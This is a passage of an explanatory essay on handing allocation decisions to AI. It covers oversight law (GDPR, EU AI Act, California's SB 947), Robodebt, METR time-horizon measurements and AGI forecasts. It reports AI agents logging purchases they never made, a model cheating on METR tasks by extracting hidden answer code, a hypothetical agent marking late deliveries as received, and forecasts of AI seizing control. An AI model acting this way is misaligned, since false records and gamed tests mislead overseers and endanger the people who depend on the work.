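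Ordinary businesses are now adopting AI agents one task at a time. *FATKID Partners with Joud Cafe to Deploy its AI Agent, Adonis*, a November 2026 company announcement in Entrepreneur Middle East, describes an agent that will monitor 15 cafés in Abu Dhabi and Dubai and alert staff to problems. According to the announcement, managers will keep control of all operational decisions, and people approve each automated task at first, then let it run independently once they have validated it. Managers can still have control if they can take a task back, but they will no longer see each decision before it takes effect.

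A short trial can miss rare errors. Suppose an automated task goes seriously wrong once in 200 cases. The chance that 50 trial cases contain no serious errors is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%, so a manager would usually see none and approve the task. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, she would need to check about 600 cases. A busy café might place 600 bread orders in a couple of years, but a medicines agency that plans deliveries once a quarter would need far longer to produce that many plans.

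### From a shop to a medical store

These experiments show that agents can handle purchases, phone calls and permits well enough to open a business, and that they lose track of things in ways that people on site tend to notice. They provide much less evidence about whether an agent would manage better than a person. Andon Labs didn't give a human manager the same money and a similar shop, so there is no control group like the one in Sierra Leone's trial. The businesses were also new, so no experienced managers lost their jobs or skills, and the experiments didn't test step 3 of the argument.

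The financial results don't carry over directly to a hospital supply system or a food programme, which can be much larger than a shop. Luna's AI cost about $4,000 a month. A shop with sales of $4,000 a month can't afford that, but it would be a small expense for an agency that supplies a thousand clinics.

The same mistakes would do more harm in a hospital than in a shop. A shop will eventually use six thousand napkins, and a customer who finds no bun can go next door, but a hospital that runs out of insulin has no such leeway. When Vendo received dozens of requests at once, it recorded items as bought that it hadn't bought. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. False records like these would be especially dangerous in a hospital, because a pharmacist who reads that insulin is on its way has no reason to order more. Hospitals also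 handle many orders at once, and Petersson says his agents do worst under that condition.

Another difficulty is deciding who is responsible for an AI manager's mistakes. In InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026), an academic at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology asks who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. A court could probably settle this for a café with two baristas and one company behind it, but it might struggle with a food programme, where a bad order could pass through donors, a contractor, local officials and drivers before anyone went hungry.

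A shop also gets daily feedback from its customers through sales. Sales are a crude measure of success, but in San Francisco and Stockholm they fell far enough short for everyone to see that something was wrong. A food programme gives its goods away, and the families it misses may not appear in its records. A manager that had replaced one goal with another unnoticed could therefore appear efficient for much longer than Mona did.

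Petersson recommends that companies let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business to find out how close it is to replacing them. A public agency could use the same method to find out where the agent fails. For a year, the agent would receive the same information as the agency's planners and draft every order and delivery, but it would have no power to carry them out. The agency could then compare both sets of plans with what clinics turned out to need, including in weeks when a road closed or a supplier failed. The planners would stay in practice because they would still be doing the work.

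## Laws and institutions that keep people in charge

An agency that let an AI manager place its orders would still have to answer for them, because courts, appeal panels and voters hold people and organisations responsible for what their software does. This accountability is the strongest reason to expect human control over scarce goods to last, even if programs come to allocate them better than staff do.

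### Why accountability may keep people in control

Nobody can sue, fine or jail a program, so a person harmed by its mistake turns to the organisation that used it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its website's chatbot was responsible for giving a bereaved passenger wrong advice about fares, and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. An organisation that has to pay for its software's errors has a reason to employ people who can find and stop them.

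Appeals add to the pressure, because an organisation must then defend its refusal before someone who did not make the decision. Politicians also face consequences for failures. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of a program that scored applications for risk.

An organisation can also stop using a program. When England cancelled exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers proposed for school leavers. The model lowered almost 40% of the grades, which threatened many students' university places. Students received their results on 13 August. By 17 August, after protests, the government had abandoned the model and let students keep their teachers' grades.

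The exam model was unusually easy to withdraw. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers expected, and Ofqual already had the teachers' grades on file to use instead. An agency whose food register drops a few families each week is unlikely to face as large a protest, and it may have no replacement ready.

Holding an institution accountable does not guarantee that anyone there examines individual decisions. A drug company is liable for a harmful drug even if nobody there fully understands how it works, and a ministry could be liable for a program whose recommendations its staff always follow. If lawmakers want a person to make the decisions, they have to require it.

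### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

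A German case narrowed a loophole that the word "solely" seems to leave, in which an employer has software make the judgement and a clerk press the button. SCHUFA, a credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that lenders made the actual decisions.

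Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the credit agency SCHUFA makes such a decision when it produces a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, people in OQ's position would get no explanation, because the agency would owe them none if it had decided nothing, and the bank did not know how the score worked. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. That matters for goods such as nursing care, where few of the people refused ever appeal.

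Under the ruling, a score's effect in practice matters more than who signs the form, so how often staff follow the score could serve as legal evidence. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the European judges relied on this finding, so a company in another case could argue that its facts are different. Suppose a benefits office follows 990 of the 1,000 refusals a program proposes. If its staff examined each file and reached the same answer independently, the program may not have determined the outcome, but the office would need records of that work to show it.

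It is less certain that the ruling covers a recommendation made and used within one organisation, because the judges were worried about circumvention in an arrangement between three parties: the agency, the lender and the borrower.

Article 22 also protects people only from decisions made about them as individuals. Software like Sierra Leone's divides medicines among clinics, so a patient whose clinic receives too little has no decision about her to contest. Large allocations of this kind can affect far more people than a loan refusal does, but Article 22 largely doesn't cover them.

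### The duty to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act imposes extra requirements on AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to *Essential Services Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, these include systems that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. They also include systems that rank emergency calls, dispatch ambulances or triage emergency patients. A program like Telangana's, which helped to cancel food cards, would probably count as high-risk if a European authority used it.

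The category for benefits excludes software that only helps people apply and, according to the European Commission's examples, systems that only recommend which official should assess an application. The second exclusion is based on the assumption that the choice of official matters little. If one official approves 80% of similar applications and another 50%, a program that chooses between them strongly affects who gets help.

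The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the law, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice faults, interpret their output and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and stop it safely. These requirements cover most of what a reviewer needs except time. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to give overseers the necessary support, which a court might read to include enough time.

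Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. It doesn't require two people to confirm other decisions, such as cancelling a family's benefits.

Regulators can easily check whether an AI system has a stop button, but it is much harder to establish whether the person overseeing the system would know when to press it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a lack of clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether overseers understand a system well enough. An organisation could meet all the design requirements and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

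The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Leaseurope, 2026), such as medical devices (National Law Review, 2026).

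### American rules on medical coverage

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but several rules require a person to make particular medical decisions.

| Rule | Decisions covered | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules for coverage from 2024 | Private insurers' decisions under the public programme for older and disabled Americans | Judge medical necessity from the patient's own history, notes and doctor's recommendations. A physician or another suitably expert professional must review a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it |
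| WISeR, a pilot in six states planned for 2026 to 2031 | Approval of selected treatments, such as some knee operations and nerve-stimulator implants, under traditional Medicare | A licensed clinician must decide against payment before the company can recommend refusing it |
| California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025 | Health insurers' decisions to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity | A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional must decide, considering the patient's records and circumstances |

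Under February 2024 guidance from the agency that runs Medicare, an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, but it may not end coverage on the prediction alone. Someone has to reassess the patient before the insurer sends notice that coverage will end. The nH Predict lawsuit makes this requirement important, because a reassessment produces evidence that was not in the forecast.

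Under Medicare's WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) program, private technology companies use AI to review requests for care and receive a share of the spending they avoid. If a company's share were 10%, it would earn $1,000 by refusing a $10,000 operation. Medicare adjusts the payments for quality and can audit the companies, but the licensed clinician who must decide each refusal is still under pressure to refuse, because their employer profits from refusals.

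All these rules are stricter about refusing care than about approving it. That makes sense for insurance, where a mistaken approval mostly costs money. It would not work for donor livers, because giving a liver to one patient means denying it to everyone else on the list. A law on scarce goods would have to specify who may choose between patients.

California has since restricted AI outside insurance too. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

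### California's law on dismissals

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027, an employer in California may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot do so, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output.

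*SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) lets the reviewer use either the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, colleagues' reviews and witness interviews. This choice could make the review superficial. Suppose a program flags a worker for arriving late three times. A reviewer who checks only the clock-in records will confirm the count but will not learn that the worker's train broke down. An interview might reveal this, but the law does not require one.

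An employer that relied primarily on an automated system must tell the employee so in writing and state that a person corroborated the result. The employee can then ask for a description of their own data. These rules make it harder to automate decisions secretly, but National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the law does not define "primarily". The word is hard to apply to cases like the San Francisco shop whose AI manager recommended a dismissal only after a person had hinted at it.

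Enforcement is weaker than in earlier drafts, some of which would have let workers sue for damages themselves (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). The final version relies on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If corroborating a decision costs an employer $120 in staff time and officials detect one violation in ten, the expected penalty for skipping it is only $50. The threat of punitive damages and legal fees may therefore matter more than the fixed penalty. However, once someone shows in a case that a system played a part in the decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

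Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), that bill would have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, protected contractors as well as employees, and in most cases required employers to give notice before using a system.

### How legal limits can loosen

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after it left the EU. *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, guidance from the country's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists the same few permitted cases. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced the article with Articles 22A to 22D (Eduverse, *Automated individual decision-making*).

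The new articles loosen the limits by letting an organisation make most significant decisions without human involvement on almost any lawful ground for using personal data. The organisation must still tell the person about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use health data or other sensitive information remain tightly restricted, so a council handing out food vouchers gains more freedom than a transplant service.

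Where the Act allows automated decisions, a person no longer has to be involved before the decision is made, and has to review it afterwards only if somebody objects. In the American figures on nursing facilities, patients and their providers challenged 18% of refusals. If people in Britain challenged a similar share of automated refusals, no human would review the other 82% or so.

One change in the Act does strengthen people's protection. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", which gives people grounds to challenge a decision that a human merely rubber-stamped. But ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so a government could weaken this protection without passing a new Act.

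The EU came close to a similar change. The European Commission proposed that Article 22 should no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states later dropped the idea. These episodes and the delay to the AI Act show that legal limits depend on continuing political support. Anyone who argues that people will keep control because the law requires it has to assume that the law will stay in place as automation becomes cheaper.

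### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveys 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do the job the policies give them. The experiments on reviewers partly support this. He also argues that the promise of oversight helps governments adopt flawed programs, because officials can answer any objection by pointing to the person who checks the results. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of those who chose or built the program.

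Suppose a program wrongly refuses 6% of applicants for housing aid, and a council would reject it for this reason. The supplier promises that a caseworker will check every refusal. Councillors assume that caseworkers will catch 90% of the errors, which would leave 0.6% of applicants wrongly refused, and they buy the program. If caseworkers catch only 15% of the errors, 5.1% of applicants are wrongly refused. The council has then adopted a program it would have rejected without the promise of review, and most of the errors remain.

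Green proposes that agencies justify a system before they use it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. In the example, the council would have to test its caseworkers first and defend the figure of 5.1% in public.

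Sierra Leone did part of this in a trial before the national rollout. The trial did not test whether managers would notice a bad proposal, so it did not produce the evidence about oversight that Green wants.

Several objections to Green have some merit. Reviewers sometimes succeed, as the staff of the Allegheny County hotline did when they resisted faulty scores. Approval in advance cannot catch a fault that appears later, such as the untested change that altered the British liver list in 2019, so an agency would still need people to watch the system in use. Waiting for approval would also delay treatment. If a program would let a ministry treat 500 more patients a year, a six-month approval process would leave about 250 people untreated.

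These replies mainly support scaling the procedure to the stakes and keeping human review as well. They don't answer Green's point that an agency should have evidence before it claims that review will make a program safe. A more troubling objection is that democratic approval may not protect an unpopular minority. Elected ministers approved one of the worst automated schemes on record because they expected it to recover money from people on welfare.

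### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared people's annual income in tax office records with the fortnightly income they had reported to the welfare agency, Centrelink. Staff had previously treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt, people had to explain the difference themselves, often with payslips several years old. If they did not, the program could divide the annual figure by 26 and treat the result as their income for each fortnight.

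Averaging creates false debts for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other half. Her annual earnings are A$26,000, which the program averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the program calculates that she was entitled to only A$150 a fortnight. It then bills her for a false debt of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights she received the benefit, or A$5,850 in total.

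At its peak, Robodebt began about 20,000 such reviews a week, roughly as many as the agency had once begun in a year. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers warn that the plan does not fit the welfare law |
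| July 2015 | A pilot begins |
| Mid-2016 | The automated online version begins |
| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, rules that averaging alone cannot establish a debt |
| November 2019 | The government stops relying on averaging alone, and the Federal Court declares one woman's debt unlawful |
| May 2020 | The government announces refunds |
| June 2021 | The Federal Court approves a class action settlement |
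| July 2023 | A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, condemns the scheme |

The government stopped the practice only when it was about to lose in court, more than four years after the pilot began and 32 months after Carney's ruling. That ruling helped only one person. The department did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level for other people to use.

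The same thing nearly happened in the Federal Court. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the department reduced her debt to zero, and her case ended without a ruling. It also recalculated Deanna Amato's debt, from about A$2,750 to less than A$2. But the government had seized her tax refund to pay the original sum, and she could still claim interest on it, which allowed her case to continue until the government conceded that the debt was unlawful.

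Robodebt is evidence that people can regain control of an automated system. Ministers could have switched it off at any time in those four years, so the scheme was not a case of the irreversible dependence in step 5. They lacked a reason to act, because the scheme was supposed to save money and most of the people it harmed had little influence. Individual appeals succeeded but did not change the rule, and the royal commission began only after the scheme had ended. Refunds could not undo all the harm, and the commission heard from families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

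The comparison with modern AI fails in several ways. The scheme's method was to divide by 26, which anyone with a payslip can check. The AI Act excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so it would probably not cover a European copy of the scheme, although Article 22 of the GDPR could. The flaw was the same in every case, so one court order could discredit the whole scheme. An AI system that misjudges families for different reasons might require thousands of separate investigations, and its owner could replace the model before any of them finished.

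People could test modern AI with invented cases, as they could have tested Robodebt, so it would not be harder to challenge in every respect. Such tests might have exposed Robodebt's flaw in an afternoon.

Stopping was also unusually easy for Australia, because it could stop raising debts without interrupting anyone's benefits. A health ministry that switched off its only system for planning deliveries would need a replacement before the next lorries left.

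## How soon larger decisions could pass to AI

Australia's government let Robodebt raise debts that no official had checked, although the program could do little more than divide people's annual income by 26 to estimate what they earned each fortnight. So an organisation can hand over decisions long before software is good at making them, and it can also wait for years after the software is good enough. A single date for when AI "takes over" would hide these gaps, so it is more useful to ask separately when AI can do a task, when organisations use it, when people stop reviewing its decisions, when it chooses the objective, and when people can no longer take control back.

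### What has already happened

Organisations already use AI for some allocation tasks. Sierra Leone's government, for example, uses it to divide medicines among clinics. In some other settings, people no longer review each decision. Algorithms trade shares without anyone approving each trade, and the AI agent at Andon Market ordered the stock itself.

Organisations much more rarely let an AI system set the objective. The closest case is the Stockholm café, where the agent avoided waste at the expense of profit, and the café's owners could have corrected that at any time. In the best-documented cases, people have also kept the ability to take back control. Australia ended Robodebt, England dropped its exam model within days, and British surgeons went back to choosing liver recipients during the pandemic. But few organisations have tried to work without their software for a month, so nobody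 knows how many could.

These were mostly narrow tasks. Larger decisions would include how to run a country's whole medicine supply, which takes reliable work over many steps, and how to divide a health budget between malaria and surgery, which takes judgement about what matters.

### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. The hundred or more tasks mainly involve programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR times skilled professionals on most of them. Each model tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time people needed. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the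 time, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts success four times in five.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average, so a model may do much better or worse on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could make good use of such a model, but only by working out in advance which tasks it fails.

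*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the 50% horizon of leading models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

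Long horizons are hard to measure. METR called estimates above 16 hours unreliable on its previous set of tasks, and METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had cut recent models' figures by up to 20%. Cheating can change the result far more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

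| How METR treated cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. For an agency thinking of giving an AI agent control of its deliveries, the cheating is more worrying than the uncertainty. An agent told to reduce recorded shortages might mark late deliveries as received, and the agency's figures would improve while clinics ran out of supplies.

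### Why a manager needs more than 80%

The length of task an AI agent can handle depends on how reliable it must be. Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of 16-hour tasks and 80% of four-hour tasks, which are odds of 1 to 1 and 4 to 1. On the type of curve METR uses, cutting the task length to a quarter again would multiply the odds by four again, to 16 to 1 on a one-hour task.

| Time a person would need | Odds of success | Chance of success |
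|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |

To succeed 99% of the time, this agent would have to stick to tasks of about ten minutes. That estimate comes from extending the curve further than anyone has checked. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

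Even a 99% success rate on each task may be too low for a manager, whose work is a chain of tasks. To supply forty clinics for a month, the manager of a medical store might have to complete thirty steps, such as counting stock, confirming orders, booking lorries and paying for fuel. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and failures are independent, it has about a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of getting all thirty right. Roughly three months a year would include at least one failure. At 95% a step, the chance of getting all thirty right would be only 21%.

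A failed step need not ruin the month. Human managers make mistakes too, and much of their skill lies in noticing and correcting them. If someone caught and fixed nine out of ten of the agent's failures in time, a 99% success rate per step would in effect rise to 99.9%, and the whole chain would succeed 97% of the time. An agent that can tell when something has gone wrong may therefore be more useful than one that fails slightly less often. Andon Labs' agents were weak at recognizing when something had gone wrong.

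### From tests to workplaces

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can score the results. Most jobs are messier. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. The November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to a report in *MIT Technology Review* cited in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Dividing a budget between malaria and surgery is more like these tasks than like repairing a program, because no automatic check can show that the answer is right.

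Records from inside AI companies suggest that the tasks AI can complete are much shorter than tests indicate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* found that AI could complete research tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. Naam had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's trend were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

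Part of this gap may arise because METR and the company time work differently. METR times skilled people who are new to a project. An expert who knows the project well might be up to ten times as fast, so the same job would count as shorter inside a company. Even a full tenfold difference would leave a gap of about three or four times. Researchers may also give AI harder work as it improves, which would keep its success rate down. The company figures are a better guide to ordinary work than the tests, but they too come from AI research, not from running a supply chain.

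### How far organisations have gone

Organisations are adopting AI agents quickly, though mostly for office work. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of respondents at firms with revenue above $1 billion said their employers were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Scaling means that a firm has moved beyond trials. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the consulting firm's online survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June. Of those respondents, 36% worked for organisations of that size, so the 40% is a share of roughly 620 people. Across all respondents, 12% reported scaling agents in IT but only 3% in manufacturing.

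A firm that uses an agent to sort emails counts the same in these figures as one that lets an agent place orders, so the figures provide little evidence of when people stop reviewing decisions. Firms have also been poor at predicting AI's effect on their own staff. In the previous year's survey, the share of respondents who expected their workforce to shrink was about double the share who now report that it did.

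Change has been much faster inside Anthropic. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the measure doesn't cover who decides which projects receive computing power, probably the closest thing in an AI company to allocating a scarce good. Few organisations have staff who know AI as well as Anthropic's do, so change elsewhere may be slower.

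Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic before publishing an outside assessment in November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that test scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI, while people remained in control of the research. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

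### Forecasts of different events

If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, capable systems could arrive much sooner than past trends suggest. Forecasters disagree about this, and they are also predicting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that questioned AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with strong records of prediction. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will be able to replace AI researchers, most recently in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

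| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047, on the same condition |
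| Lifland and colleagues | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

AI could replace AI researchers years before it outperforms lawyers, accountants and hospital planners at an acceptable price, so an early date for one and a late date for the other can both be right. The last row of the table is much harder to reconcile with 2050. The experts' 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

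The survey closed in May, six months before METR's report on Anthropic, and its short-term forecasts already looked low. The experts' median forecast for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, shortly before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates move a great deal. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for automating an AI company's programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave AI that could replace researchers a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group based its new dates mainly on one heavily redacted report from METR, which moved the forecast a long way. The group published the dates quickly and warned that the modelling might contain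 errors. Better evidence could reverse the change.

Time horizons are also hard to convert into dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon would be enough to automate programming, or whether any finite horizon would. A medicines agency would find it even harder to say what horizon an AI would need to do its planners' work.

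Some forecasters think people could lose control abruptly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very many people or the government is overthrown. The magazine describes this timeline as an outlier, even among people who worry about such risks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi considers a loss of control over the future during 2027 realistic but unlikely. He puts the chance of AI that could replace AI researchers that year at somewhat under 50%. A seizure of power would skip the slow stages in which institutions adopt AI and people review its decisions less and less, so a ministry that watched only for those stages would get no warning.

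None of these forecasts covers when a ministry will stop reviewing its software's decisions or let the software decide whose need counts most. AGI could exist for years without any government giving it that authority, and Telangana gave great influence over food cards to a record-matching program that was nowhere close to AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI will affect people's ability to make difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Improvement was expected by 58% of experts and 37% of the public, while 39% of the public expected people to get worse. That skill affects whether anyone will be able to take over from the software, but the question didn't cover how much authority AI will have.

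### What could bring the dates forward or push them back

Staff shortages can lead a ministry to stop reviewing an AI's decisions sooner, even if AI makes no further progress. Suppose that an agent able to run a national medicine supply goes on sale in January 2028. A careful ministry might spend a year buying it, a year running it alongside human planners and a year reviewing everything it orders, then stop reviewing routine orders in 2031. A ministry that has just lost half its planners might stop reviewing them in the first month, three years earlier, with the same agent.

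An emergency can increase or reduce reliance on software, and an increase is more likely where no trusted human alternative is ready. In the pandemic, England's exam regulator used a model because it had no exam results and distrusted the teachers' grades, whereas the transplant service let surgeons, who were used to choosing recipients, bypass its formula.

Serious incidents can make organisations and governments more cautious. After AI agents carried out several hacking attacks in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, but President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia did not. Releases have continued, and Zvi's *AI #196* mentions two new OpenAI models in late November. Zvi also describes a dispute over "Handoverism",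 the idea that building very powerful AI would mean handing power to it. Critics accuse Anthropic of planning such a handover, and Amodei has replied at length.

A pause in training would delay new abilities more than it would delay delegation. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a three-month pause would leave them a little over half as long as they would otherwise have been. It would not affect the models that organisations can already buy, or simple programs like Sierra Leone's. Rules on review act more directly on delegation, but the EU's requirements for public benefits do not start until December 2027.

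### Signs to watch for

Each change would leave evidence that an agency or an outside auditor could collect, although some of the most obvious signs are misleading.

| Change | Useful sign | Misleading sign |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the task | In a year-long trial alongside the planners, its plans serve patients at least as well, including when roads close | A high score on programming tests |
| Organisations use it | A growing share of real orders begins with its proposals | Staff say they use AI |
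| People stop reviewing it | Errors that auditors plant in its proposals reach the clinics | Staff accept every proposal |
| It chooses the objective | Priorities change after a software update, and no official approved the change | The software suggests a new target, which officials debate and adopt |
| People cannot take control back | The agency cannot rebuild another way of working before patients run out of medicine | The agency has used the same system for ten years |

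Whether an agency can realistically cancel its planning software depends on how long clinics' stock would last and how long it would take to replace the software. Suppose that clinics hold three months' stock and that the agency would need a year to train planners or install another system. Cancelling would leave nine months without planned deliveries, so the agency could not realistically do it. If it kept a few planners in practice who could take over within two months, it could cancel safely. An agency could measure and publish both periods every year, so that people would see the margin shrinking while there was still time to hire planners.
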